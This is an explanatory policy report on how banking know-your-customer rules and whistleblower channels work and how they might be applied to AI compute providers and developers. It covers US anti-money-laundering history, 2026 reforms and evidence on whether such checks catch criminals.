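# Know-your-customer rules and whistleblower channels in the governance of AI and dual-use technology

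## What are customer checks and whistleblower channels, and what are they meant to detect?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to identify its customers, verify who they are, judge how risky they are and watch for warning signs. Whistleblower channels let people with inside access report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Banks are the best-known users of KYC rules, which they apply to counter money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Whistleblower law covers many more industries. In the United States, more than fifty federal statutes protect people who report, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since 2023, companies, academics and government advisers have proposed applying both tools to artificial intelligence.

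Regulators need customer checks and whistleblower channels because they see very little on their own. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the most capable AI systems are developed inside private companies, authorities often rely on what those companies report about themselves, and the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. But a firm that rents out computers knows who pays and how much computing they used. A sales manager may know where a shipment really went, and an engineer knows whether a safety test took place. Customer checks are meant to get this kind of information to authorities from suppliers, and whistleblower channels from insiders.

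### How the two tools differ

The law requires suppliers to carry out customer checks before a sale and throughout the relationship, whether or not anything looks wrong. These checks, called customer due diligence, cover who the customer is, who ultimately owns or controls it (the beneficial owner) and what it wants the product for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the aim as verifying a client's "identity and intent". Identity is easier to verify because a passport or company register can provide much of the evidence. No comparable record exists for intent, so a supplier mostly has to infer it from whether the customer's behaviour matches what the customer has said.

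Whistleblower reports arrive irregularly. Months or years may pass before a particular person decides to make one. Many whistleblowers have no duty to report anything, as the legal scholar DeMott (2021) points out in *Whistleblowers*, and what finally moves them is often unknowable. But employees pick up their information as a by-product of their work, while an outsider, such as an investor betting against a fraudulent company, has to spend money to find it.

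In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers in their sample of cases from 1978 to 2020 worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample comes from lists of well-known whistleblowers who succeeded in reaching someone, so these percentages are probably too high for whistleblowers as a whole. Still, they show why whistleblower channels are appealing, since an insider may know the whole story while a customer file usually contains only part of it. *A Public Calling for Private Employees* repeats a claim that private-sector employees detect and prevent more crime than regulators, police and auditors combined, which is hard to test because nobody knows how much crime stays hidden.

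A whistleblower channel is only the route a report takes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protection as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct. Beri and Baker use "whistleblower programme" to mean a central office that receives and investigates tips and offers incentives such as money or protection.

A supplier checking a buyer from outside can also refuse to sell if it dislikes what it finds, a power that whistleblowers inside an organisation usually lack. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) traces this distinction to the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who in 1986 contrasted whistleblowers with gatekeepers, third parties that can prevent misconduct by withholding their support. A familiar weakness of gatekeepers is that they may earn their income from the people they check. An auditor's client can take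 its business elsewhere, which makes the auditor less independent, and a supplier under KYC rules has a similar conflict of interest.

### What the suppliers sell

EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* uses the European Union's legal definition of dual-use items, which is items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. People also use the term more loosely for things whose harmful use need not be military, such as synthetic DNA. Most demand for such goods is legitimate, so a ban would do a great deal of damage, and regulators focus on who is buying rather than what is for sale.

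Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models (build them from data) and later to run them. The usual measure of compute is the total number of arithmetic operations. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could carry out at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Egan and Heim (2023) observe in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out such totals from their invoices.

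Regulators like compute because it is hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, explains that advanced AI needs a lot of compute, that compute sits in physical machines others can find, count and withhold, and that few companies have much of it. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy. But Egan and Heim acknowledge that monitoring the largest users of compute will miss some less advanced models that don't take much compute to train and already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

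Many developers do not own the machines they train on. A data centre for advanced AI houses tens of thousands of specialised chips and is very expensive to build, so they rent capacity over the internet from a compute provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In this arrangement, called cloud rental, the chips stay in the provider's building. This matters for oversight because the provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad.

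Most people who use AI never rent chips. They type into an application or write software that sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes this arrangement for OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's machines while customers only submitted prompts and received outputs. An AI company that sells access this way has customers of its own. BlueDot's introduction to the subject therefore sets out two customer checks, one by cloud providers on developers and one by AI companies on users. If a developer instead publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it and the developer has no customer to check.

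### Three kinds of problematic actor

Neither tool covers everyone whom a regulator might worry about.

Customer checks are well suited to detecting a bad customer of an honest supplier, because they examine who owns the buyer and how the product will be used. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, but a company registered in America looks like a domestic buyer on an order form. CBS News found in November 2026 that US-based companies with Chinese owners had obtained Nvidia's chips and that some had then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether any of those deals broke a rule depends on who ended up using the chips. A whistleblower could help only if someone inside the buying company, or close to the deal, came forward, and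 a small front company may not employ anyone willing to do so.

Suppliers can also look away from diversion, or their own people can take part in it. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, one of them a senior vice president and board member, with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that two of them directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. The authorities also say the men used fabricated documents and staged bogus equipment for audits. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which said the men had acted against its policies.

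A customer check does little against a scheme like the alleged one, because the accused worked on the side that does the checking. A colleague in sales, shipping or compliance is more likely to notice. Beri and Baker therefore suggest a whistleblower programme that would bring smuggling cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency.

The developer itself can also endanger the public. In the best-documented example, which comes from outside AI, Theranos sold blood tests that did not work properly, and Tyler Shultz, a recent graduate on its laboratory staff, reported his suspicions. The AI counterpart would be a company that trains a model with dangerous abilities and conceals what its own tests found, which could happen without any suspicious buyer.

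Heim and colleagues think a compute provider could probably tell a large training run from ordinary use and measure its size. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, the provider could not establish what data went into the run or whether a particular safety evaluation took place. Some leading developers also run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues want know-your-customer rules to cover this internal use too, because a company could otherwise avoid them by not classing itself as a customer.

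Staff can see a great deal if their employer lets them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to strengthen a whistleblower system, including making sure that employees have enough information to recognise a violation. Someone who works on one isolated component of a training run may have nothing to report.

### Deterring, detecting, proving and stopping

People who disagree about whether these tools work are often judging them by different goals. A tool deters a violation if it makes someone give up a plan for fear of discovery, and detects one if it brings the violation to an authority's notice. Proving a violation takes evidence that will stand up in a court or an inquiry, and stopping it means ending the harmful activity.

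Deterrence is the hardest to observe, because an abandoned plan leaves no record. Beri and Baker rely on it when they discuss international agreements on AI. They argue that a country would be less tempted to violate an agreement if its own citizens might report the violation. That is plausible, but a year without reports could mean either that everyone complied or that the channel failed.

Customer checks and whistleblower channels both create records that can serve as evidence. After an incident, a provider's records can link computer use to a real person. DeMott notes that reports from whistleblowers, especially ones that managers ignored, become valuable documents in later investigations.

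The tools differ most in how directly their users can stop a problem. A supplier can stop a sale on its own. The international standard for banks, reproduced in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, requires a bank that cannot complete its checks to refuse the business or end the relationship. A whistleblower has to persuade somebody else to act, and DeMott's cases show how indirect this can be. Shultz wrote to a state regulator under a pseudonym, told a director (his grandfather), sent the chief executive written accounts of discrepancies in the tests, and talked at length to a reporter. DeMott judges that publication in the *Wall Street Journal* most likely brought down the company.

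In an older American case, *Dirks v. SEC*, former officers of an insurance company truthfully reported its fraud to state regulators, who at first did not act. The officers then told a securities analyst, who discussed the findings with clients, and the clients sold their shares. The state insurance authority impounded the company's records only after the share price collapsed.

### From banks to AI

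The idea of applying banks' customer checks to AI reached a wide audience on 25 May 2023, when Microsoft published its blueprint. Microsoft summarised the banking principle as verifying identities, establishing risk profiles and monitoring transactions, and extended it into what it called KY3C. Under this proposal, developers of powerful models should "know the cloud" by using licensed data centres. The company dealing directly with a customer should know that customer where uses are sensitive. The public should be able to "know the content" through labels on AI-produced material. Only the second part is a customer check in the banks' sense. Microsoft also had a stake as a large operator of such data centres, although its proposal would have put duties on its own business and let developers build and license their own.

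Egan and Heim turned the idea into a detailed proposal in October 2023, crediting Microsoft and earlier AI researchers. Under the export rules, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could still rent one through the cloud, and American providers did not have to verify who their customers were before granting access. Egan and Heim proposed giving providers the main duties of banks, including identifying beneficial owners and reporting high-risk customers to the government, but only above a large threshold of compute. They wanted to close the export gap and give the government early knowledge of powerful new models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* later called applying KYC to compute a natural extension of its success in finance. The analogy is reasonable, since airlines also have to check passengers on the state's behalf, but KYC's success in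 finance is an empirical claim, and the case for copying the banks depends rather heavily on it.

In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies and other researchers signed an open letter arguing for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. A 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which gives the views of independent scientists and not of the UN, listed whistleblower protections as one of four ways to verify what developers say about their systems. The other three were audits by people, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, and hardware that provides evidence of what a chip has been doing.

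Here the employee's role is wider than reporting a crime. Protection would let staff confirm or contradict their employer's claims about how it builds and operates its models. The board had a practical reason to look beyond the machines. Some employees already know what their company did, while existing techniques for examining a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify the company's claims to an outsider. Expert estimates for hardware that could verify such claims between rival states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

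## How does a bank check its customers?

Egan and Heim want compute providers to adapt the procedure banks use to check customers. Suppose, for example, that Calder Components, an invented company registered in Delaware that sells electronic parts to repair shops, wants an account at an American bank. It expects to receive about $200,000 a month, nearly all by transfer from American customers, and to pay suppliers in Texas and Taiwan.

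### Opening the account

The bank first has to establish that Calder exists. It collects the company's name, address and taxpayer number, compares them with formation documents or a commercial database, and screens the name against sanctions lists.

The bank then looks for the company's beneficial owners, using two tests that National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) sets out. Under the ownership test, the bank must identify everyone who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company's equity. Under the control test, it must also identify one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, even if that person owns none of it.

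A bank calculates an indirect stake by multiplying the stakes along the chain of ownership. Suppose Ana owns 40% of Calder and a holding company owns the other 60%. Ben owns half of the holding company, and his two cousins own a quarter each. Ben's indirect stake is 0.5 × 60% = 30%, and each cousin's is 15%. The bank therefore records Ana, Ben and the general manager of Calder, but it doesn't have to record the cousins. At most four people can meet the ownership test. If a company has five equal owners, none of them meets it, so the bank's file would name only a manager.

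The bank takes a name, date of birth, address and identifying number for each person on the list, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. It then verifies these details, for example against a passport. This confirms that Ben is a real person and is who he claims to be, but not whether he holds his shares on behalf of somebody else. The bank may take Calder's word that Ben owns his share unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on it.

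If Calder opens a second account next year, the bank can usually skip the ownership questions. Until February 2026 it had to repeat them for every new account. It now has to ask again only if it learns something that undermines the earlier answers or if its own risk procedures require an update, according to Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026).

The bank also needs to understand what the account is for. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) points out that an incorporation certificate does not explain an account's purpose or show whether later activity fits it. So the bank records Calder's line of business, expected payments and trading partners, and gives the company a risk rating. A domestic parts dealer that handles little cash would probably rate low or medium. A dealer that exported to countries known for re-routing goods to Russia, or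 that had a foreign official among its owners, would rate high.

A high rating leads to enhanced due diligence. The bank might ask for contracts and for evidence of where the owners' money came from, search the news for their names, require a senior manager's approval and review the account more often. These checks are useful only if the bank acts on the results. In August 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, fined UBS Financial Services $125 million. According to Troutman's summary, FinCEN's findings included a failure to act on negative news about high-risk customers with ties to Russia and Latin America. Those weak checks contributed to hundreds of late suspicious activity reports.

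### From an alert to a report

Eight months later, Calder's account starts to receive batches of money orders, followed by transfers from a freight company in Georgia. Most of the money leaves within two days for a new supplier in Hong Kong. The bank's monitoring software compares these payments with its rules and Calder's profile and produces an alert.

An alert may have an innocent explanation, such as a new export contract. An investigator at the bank reads the file, looks up the freight company and perhaps asks Calder for invoices. If the invoices make sense, the investigator records the reason and closes the alert.

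That review happens only if the software passes the alert on, and somebody has to decide when it should. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) describes a system that scored each alert and grouped the alerts by customer. It opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Staff had originally set that threshold by judgment, and some high-risk factors earned only one point. When the bank tested groups that had fallen just short of 20, between 38% and 45% of them merited a suspicious activity report. The bank kept the threshold until December 2023. A later search of old alerts found nearly 8,900 missing reports, covering almost $4 billion.

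The threshold also determines how many investigators the bank has to pay. The bank projected that lowering it would double the number of investigations and require about 750 more staff. FinCEN concluded that managers had focused on resources instead of fixing the problem, and in October 2026 it and two other Treasury agencies imposed penalties of more than $1.21 billion.

If Calder cannot produce convincing invoices, the bank must file a suspicious activity report. The OCC, a federal bank regulator, stated in a 2024 order against Bank of America that a bank must file a report if it finds an actual or suspected breach of federal law, or a transaction that looks like part of a money-laundering scheme. The bank usually has 30 days after detection to file, and for most suspicions the duty applies to amounts of $5,000 or more. In the report, the investigator describes who moved the money, how,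 and why the activity looks wrong. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, and it may keep the account open.

The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects, analyses and passes on such reports. In the United States that office is FinCEN. Its analysts can connect reports from several banks, each of which may have seen only one part of Calder's business. Police and tax investigators can also search the database of reports, often for a name they already have. They treat a report as a lead and normally obtain the underlying bank records separately if they want evidence for a trial.

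Neither the bank nor its staff may tell Calder about the report. A warned customer could empty the account, destroy records or leave the country. Secrecy also protects the employee who wrote the report and spares an innocent customer a public accusation. But if the bank has misunderstood Calder's new contract, Calder cannot correct the mistake and may lose its account without learning why. Judge and Kashyap write in *Anti-Money Laundering* that Congress strengthened this secrecy in 2001 and gave banks more protection from lawsuits over their reports. They think the changes favoured robust enforcement over transparency and privacy.

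### Thirteen quiet years

American banks adopted this procedure in stages. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, after hearings on how secret foreign accounts helped tax evaders, insider traders and organised crime. Despite its name, the Act reduced secrecy by requiring banks to keep records that investigators could obtain and to report every cash transaction above $10,000.

Judge and Kashyap recount that objections came quickly. Bankers challenged the government's power to use them as instruments of the state, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued over privacy. The Supreme Court upheld the system in a series of split decisions in the 1970s that still support it.

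The government's win in court did not produce many reports. From 1972, when the reporting rules took effect, until 1985, many banks ignored them and the government seldom punished anyone. In February 1985, the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from Swiss banks. It paid a $500,000 fine, roughly 0.04% of the unreported sum. Even so, the case caused a scandal. Other banks came forward to admit their own violations, and the number of cash reports rose steeply.

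The duty to report had not changed in 1985, but banks now had reason to think that somebody would enforce it. The penalty was probably not the only cause of the rise, since congressional hearings and a tougher law followed soon afterwards. Still, the thirteen years of weak compliance show that a reporting duty may not work as soon as it becomes law.

### Structuring

Customers with something to hide can easily avoid a bank's report because the threshold for filing one is public. Someone with $27,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of three days, and no single deposit triggers a report. Congress outlawed this practice, called structuring, in 1986, in the same act that made money laundering a federal crime. The offence is splitting the money to avoid the report, so a person can commit it even with honestly earned cash.

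Banks add up a customer's cash transactions over a day, and their software looks for repeated deposits just below the reporting threshold, because a ban on splitting deposits does not help a bank notice the practice. Suspicious activity reports cover much of what these checks miss. They depend on how a transaction looks, so a customer cannot simply compute a safe amount.

Splitting payments to stay under a threshold still works when the bank isn't monitoring the product being used. Bank rules also set a $3,000 threshold, at which a business selling money orders for cash must identify the buyer. According to Legal 500's account of the Bank of America case, two online car auction companies received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. Many were sequential, in round sums that added up to just under $3,000. They formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660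 million, or around $3,000 a group. The bank's system barely covered such deposits. Its compliance staff recommended closing one of the customers' accounts in 2022, but the team that managed the relationship objected, calling the company "a large and valued client", and the bank settled for a plan to reduce the risk.

Congress has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. That sum in 1970 would be worth more than $80,000 today, so the rule now covers many transactions that its drafters would have considered too small to report. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold for compute, if it stayed fixed, would probably cover too little over time, because developers would learn to train equally capable models with less compute. They therefore want the government to reassess it periodically. They also want compute providers to cooperate to make evasion harder, since a developer could divide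 its work among three providers much as the depositor divided the $27,000.

### From counting cash to knowing customers

Later laws extended banks' duties from reporting cash to understanding their customers. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) lists the components, often called the four pillars: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits.

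Judge and Kashyap describe how stricter rules for banks also pushed laundered funds to money services businesses, such as firms that transfer cash or exchange currency. Congress made these businesses register in 1994. But their supervision remained weaker than that of banks because FinCEN left it to the tax authority, whose oversight was far from effective according to reports Judge and Kashyap cite.

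The largest expansion followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act required financial institutions to have anti-money-laundering programmes and procedures for identifying customers, and to examine the accounts they held for foreign banks more closely. Banks had strongly resisted customer due diligence before the attacks, but it now passed without meaningful opposition. Investigators had been looking for the proceeds of past crimes, and now they also looked for money meant to fund future terrorism, which may have been legally obtained. A 2016 FinCEN rule added the two ownership tests, which banks have had to apply since 2018.

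### Spreading the rules abroad

A launderer who meets strict checks in one country can open an account in another. The Group of Seven industrial countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to coordinate action against money laundering, at first mainly of drug money. Its recommendations cover customer due diligence, record keeping, beneficial ownership and suspicious activity reports. They are not a treaty, and each government has to write them into its own law. Teams of assessors from other countries then visit to judge the result.

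The task force puts pressure on countries that perform poorly by publishing two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix specified failings under closer monitoring. The task force calls on all other countries to apply enhanced due diligence to those on the "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea, and to apply countermeasures in the worst cases. It cannot fine anyone, and much of the pressure comes from private banks, which consult the lists when they rate risk. If Calder's new supplier were in a listed country, its bank would probably ask more questions, delay the payments or decline the business. A listing can therefore raise costs for honest companies, which gives them a reason to lobby their own government for reform.

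After 2001 the United States, the International Monetary Fund and others joined in pressing countries to adopt the rules. Judge and Kashyap find that more countries did so as a result, but often implemented them less fully. A government can pass a model law fairly quickly to get off a list, but training investigators and finding willing prosecutors takes much longer.

### A register of owners, built and dismantled

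The bank took Calder's word about who owns it. The bank can check that against an ownership register, a government record of the beneficial owners that companies report. Britain has had a public register since 2016. EU countries also had public registers until the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that unrestricted access violated the privacy of the people listed.

In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2021, required a wide range of companies to tell FinCEN who owned and controlled them. Supporters argued that this would help the authorities uncover the abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. The database was to be confidential, but FinCEN could share the information with certain government agencies and with banks for their customer checks, as regreport.info's *Beneficial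 ownership proposal under 2020 AML statute out for 60-day comment period* (2021) describes.

Companies began reporting in 2024, amid lawsuits over whether the Act was constitutional. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting all American companies and American owners. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced it would delete the information Americans had already submitted, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners.

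Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would lift a burden from millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. The burden was real, since most small companies had nothing to hide and faced penalties for mistakes. The security claim is harder to accept, because reporting now depends on where a company was formed, and a Delaware company with owners in another country has nothing to report. The Chinese-owned, American-registered buyers of AI chips that CBS News investigated in 2026 fit that description.

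Banks also lose a database that they had hoped would help with their own checks (Sanneh 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). Those checks remain compulsory, so Calder's bank must still ask for the 25% owners, but it can only compare the answer with commercial data or accept it. A company willing to lie to its bank might also have lied to FinCEN, but the database would at least have given investigators two statements to compare.

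### The reforms of 2026

Regulators are also rewriting what they expect of a bank's overall programme. In April 2026 FinCEN withdrew its 2024 reform proposal and published a new one. Bessent had complained that supervisors applied a zero-tolerance approach to process and documentation. Banks had also worried that, under the 2024 version, examiners might punish them for moving staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones.

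FinCEN's new proposal separates a programme's design from its operation. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that a bank would comply if it set up a suitable programme, kept it up to date and carried it out "in all material respects". The bank would direct more attention to higher-risk customers, and FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, under which supervisors would pursue "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

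A bank could then spend less time on Calder in its quiet months and more on the car auctions. But the approach relies heavily on the bank's own judgment of who is risky, and Bank of America's scoring shows how badly a bank can get that wrong. The proposal does not excuse such failures. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists, as one example of a material failure, a bank that consistently fails to carry out its controls for lack of resources.

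In November FinCEN proposed changes to the ownership checks. Banks would keep the 25% and control tests, and the February relief for repeat accounts would become permanent. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other warning signs justify it. This provision follows an executive order by President Trump that linked unlawful immigration to financial crime. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) warns that banks that ask could face discrimination claims. The proposal does not address anti-discrimination law. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) adds that a future administration or Congress may scrutinise why banks asked and whether they passed the answers to immigration authorities. The public can comment until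 19 January 2027.

Judge and Kashyap describe the history of these rules as largely a one-way ratchet, with both aims and scope continuing to grow. The events of 2026 fit that description only partly. The government has reduced repeat checks and said it will delete the ownership data that Americans submitted. In November, FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. But the aims are still multiplying. Congress built the system to fight tax evasion and organised crime. It was extended to drugs in the 1980s and terrorism in 2001, and the administration now wants to use it against unauthorised work.

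## Do customer checks catch criminals in finance?

Critics of the banking rules usually start with how little criminal money governments recover. Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?*, estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what it recovers. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, report estimates that authorities intercept or confiscate between 0.1% and 1.1% of criminal money. These figures are weak evidence against copying the banking rules, because they are poor measures of something much broader than how well banks spot criminals.

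### How to estimate a recovery rate

Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimate that authorities take about $3 billion a year from criminals, out of $3 trillion in criminal earnings, a recovery rate of 0.1%. Pol compares that $3 billion with compliance costs of more than $300 billion, but concedes that the data are poorly validated and that the findings cannot be definitive.

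The 1.1% comes from Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016), a survey of the EU offices that trace criminal assets. Europol estimated that EU countries confiscated about €1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, out of €110 billion in yearly criminal income. Only 15 offices supplied confiscation figures. For assets that authorities had frozen but not yet confiscated, Europol averaged the national figures, leaving out the highest and lowest each year, and scaled the result up to the whole EU to get €2.4 billion a year. But each year the office with the highest figure alone reported between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, more than Europol's estimate for the whole EU. Including that office would raise the estimated share of criminal income frozen from 2.2% to at least 4%.

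The denominator, criminal profits, is no more certain. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* describes a later report in which estimates of the yearly profits of nine criminal markets ranged from €92 billion to €188 billion. Europol itself calls many such estimates "mythical numbers".

Even a perfectly measured recovery rate would be a poor test of customer checks. After a bank reports a suspicion, an analyst has to read the report, police have to investigate, prosecutors have to win, and the money still has to be there to confiscate. If the police had nobody to follow up the reports, the recovery rate would hardly change even if a bank reported every launderer among its customers. Some criminal money also never reaches a bank, because criminals spend it on more crime.

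Defenders of the rules rightly reply that the recovery rate leaves out deterrence. Suppose criminals earn $100 billion a year and the authorities recover $1 billion of it. If stricter checks then deter half the crime and recoveries fall in proportion, to $500 million, the rate is still 1%. This shows that deterrence could exist without affecting the rate, but not that it does. If the rules made laundering riskier, launderers would probably charge more for it. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the evidence and found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive.

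The cost estimates are about as rough. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, attempted a cost-benefit analysis for the EU but could not gather enough data for even one real country. He instead combined the figures governments could supply into a hypothetical country of 10 million people. This country spends about €44 million a year on anti-money laundering policy and confiscates about €0.47 million that courts could not have taken by prosecuting the underlying crime.

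That is a ratio of 93 to 1, close to Pol's 100 to 1, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Half of the cost comes from one Dutch estimate of what the private sector spends. The cost of supervision could be anywhere from €0.3 million to €112 million. Ferwerda could not put a value on five of the six benefits, including any reduction in crime.

### Countries under inspection

A better test would compare countries that tightened their rules with similar countries that did not. Fracassi and colleagues made this comparison using the Financial Action Task Force's country assessments. The task force assesses each country roughly once a decade and sets the schedule at the start of each round, so a recent change in a country's crime or economy is unlikely to affect when it is assessed. Governments also make most of their improvements soon after an assessment. On a four-point scale, average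 compliance rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after an assessment, and by only about 0.07 in the seven or so years before the next one.

The researchers matched each assessed country with five others of similar income, population and earlier compliance that were not under assessment. They compared how the two groups changed from two years before the assessment to four years after. The assessed countries recorded about 37% more money laundering cases than expected from the comparison group (reported as 31%, which is a difference in logarithms). The researchers found no clear change in any of the 14 other outcomes they tested, which included corruption cases, drug prices, overdose deaths and convictions for human trafficking.

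The rise in cases is encouraging but uncertain. The estimate is based on 635 observations, and its margin of error runs from about 7% to about 75%. Testing 15 outcomes at the usual 5% level would also produce 0.75 false positives on average even if nothing had changed, although laundering cases are the outcome one would most expect to change. And a government under assessment has a reason to open more cases regardless of what its banks do.

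The study's economic results have a more serious problem. After an assessment, trade fell by 3.7% and foreign investment rose by 8.1%. But trade had already shifted by 3.4% relative to the comparison countries, and investment by 6.8%, between two years and one year before the assessment. Those shifts are nearly as large as the supposed effects, so something other than the assessment may explain both.

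Fracassi and colleagues warn that finding no effect on crime does not prove failure. Four years may be too short, the crime data are noisy, and criminals may have moved their business to a laxer country. These cautions are reasonable, but they mean that the most careful study so far probably shows an increase in detected laundering and cannot show that crime fell.

### Asking for an untraceable company

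Three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested the checks more directly by posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company with as much confidentiality as possible. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), they describe sending more than 7,000 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in about 180 countries. International standards require these firms to establish who their client is, normally from certified identity documents. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all.

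The researchers varied the emails at random to see whether signs of risk made firms more careful. Some customers seemed to come from a country with little corruption, some from a very corrupt one, and some had a profile that suggested terrorist financing. Fewer firms answered the last group, but those that did were hardly more likely to ask for better documents. Reminding firms of the rules did not help either. When the customer offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork, demands for certified documents fell. Firms in rich countries, including the United States, did worse on average than firms in tax havens.

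Some firms that never replied may have been refusing, and others might have asked for a passport before completing a sale, so the failure rate could be lower than the replies suggest. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than any recovery rate of how suppliers respond to suspicious customers. It also matters for banks, because someone who buys a company anonymously can then open an account in that company's name. GI ACE's *Fighting illicit financial flows* (2026) still listed the central role of professional enablers among the main themes of its research.

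### Ninety launderers and ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a bank has one million customers, of whom 100 launder money. Its check catches 90% of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The check would flag 90 launderers, miss 10, and flag 9,999 innocent customers, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts would be correct. Launderers are so rare that even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms. If the bank cut its false alarm rate to 0.1%, it would still flag about 1,000 innocent customers alongside the 90 launderers.

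A second check helps a lot. If an investigator reviewed all 10,089 alerts with the same accuracy as the software, and made mistakes unrelated to the software's, 81 launderers and about 100 innocent customers would remain under suspicion, so nearly half of the bank's suspicions would be correct. But the bank would have paid for ten thousand reviews and still missed 19 launderers. In practice it would probably do worse, because a good cover story tends to fool both the software and the investigator.

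The bank then has to decide which doubtful cases to report to the authorities. The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that heavy fines push banks to report too many. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) summarises his model, in which a bank risks a fine if it fails to report a launderer but loses very little if it reports an innocent customer. Larger fines therefore encourage banks to report on thin suspicion, which makes the serious reports harder for the authorities to find. In the extreme case, a bank that reported all its customers would give the authorities no information about which ones to suspect. Takáts called this over-reporting "crying wolf". Bank staff told Jensen and colleagues that they call such filings "defensive reports".

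American numbers fit the model. Judge and Kashyap count just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022, or almost 10,000 a day. They caution that defensive reporting cannot explain the whole rise, because more kinds of business now have to report, and fraud may have grown or software may have improved. But the government's capacity to read the reports has clearly not kept up. FinCEN's entire budget in 2022 was under $200 million, or about $55 per report if it had spent all the money on reading them.

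Jensen and colleagues tested whether more reports lead to more convictions, using reports from 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 and convictions up to 2016. Countries with more reports had more laundering convictions, though doubling the reports went with less than double the convictions. The relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries and a general upward trend over time, so a country that increased its reports could not count on more convictions. This does not show that reports are useless. The data are old, countries define a report differently, and the researchers counted only laundering convictions, while a report may also help to convict someone of drug dealing or fraud.

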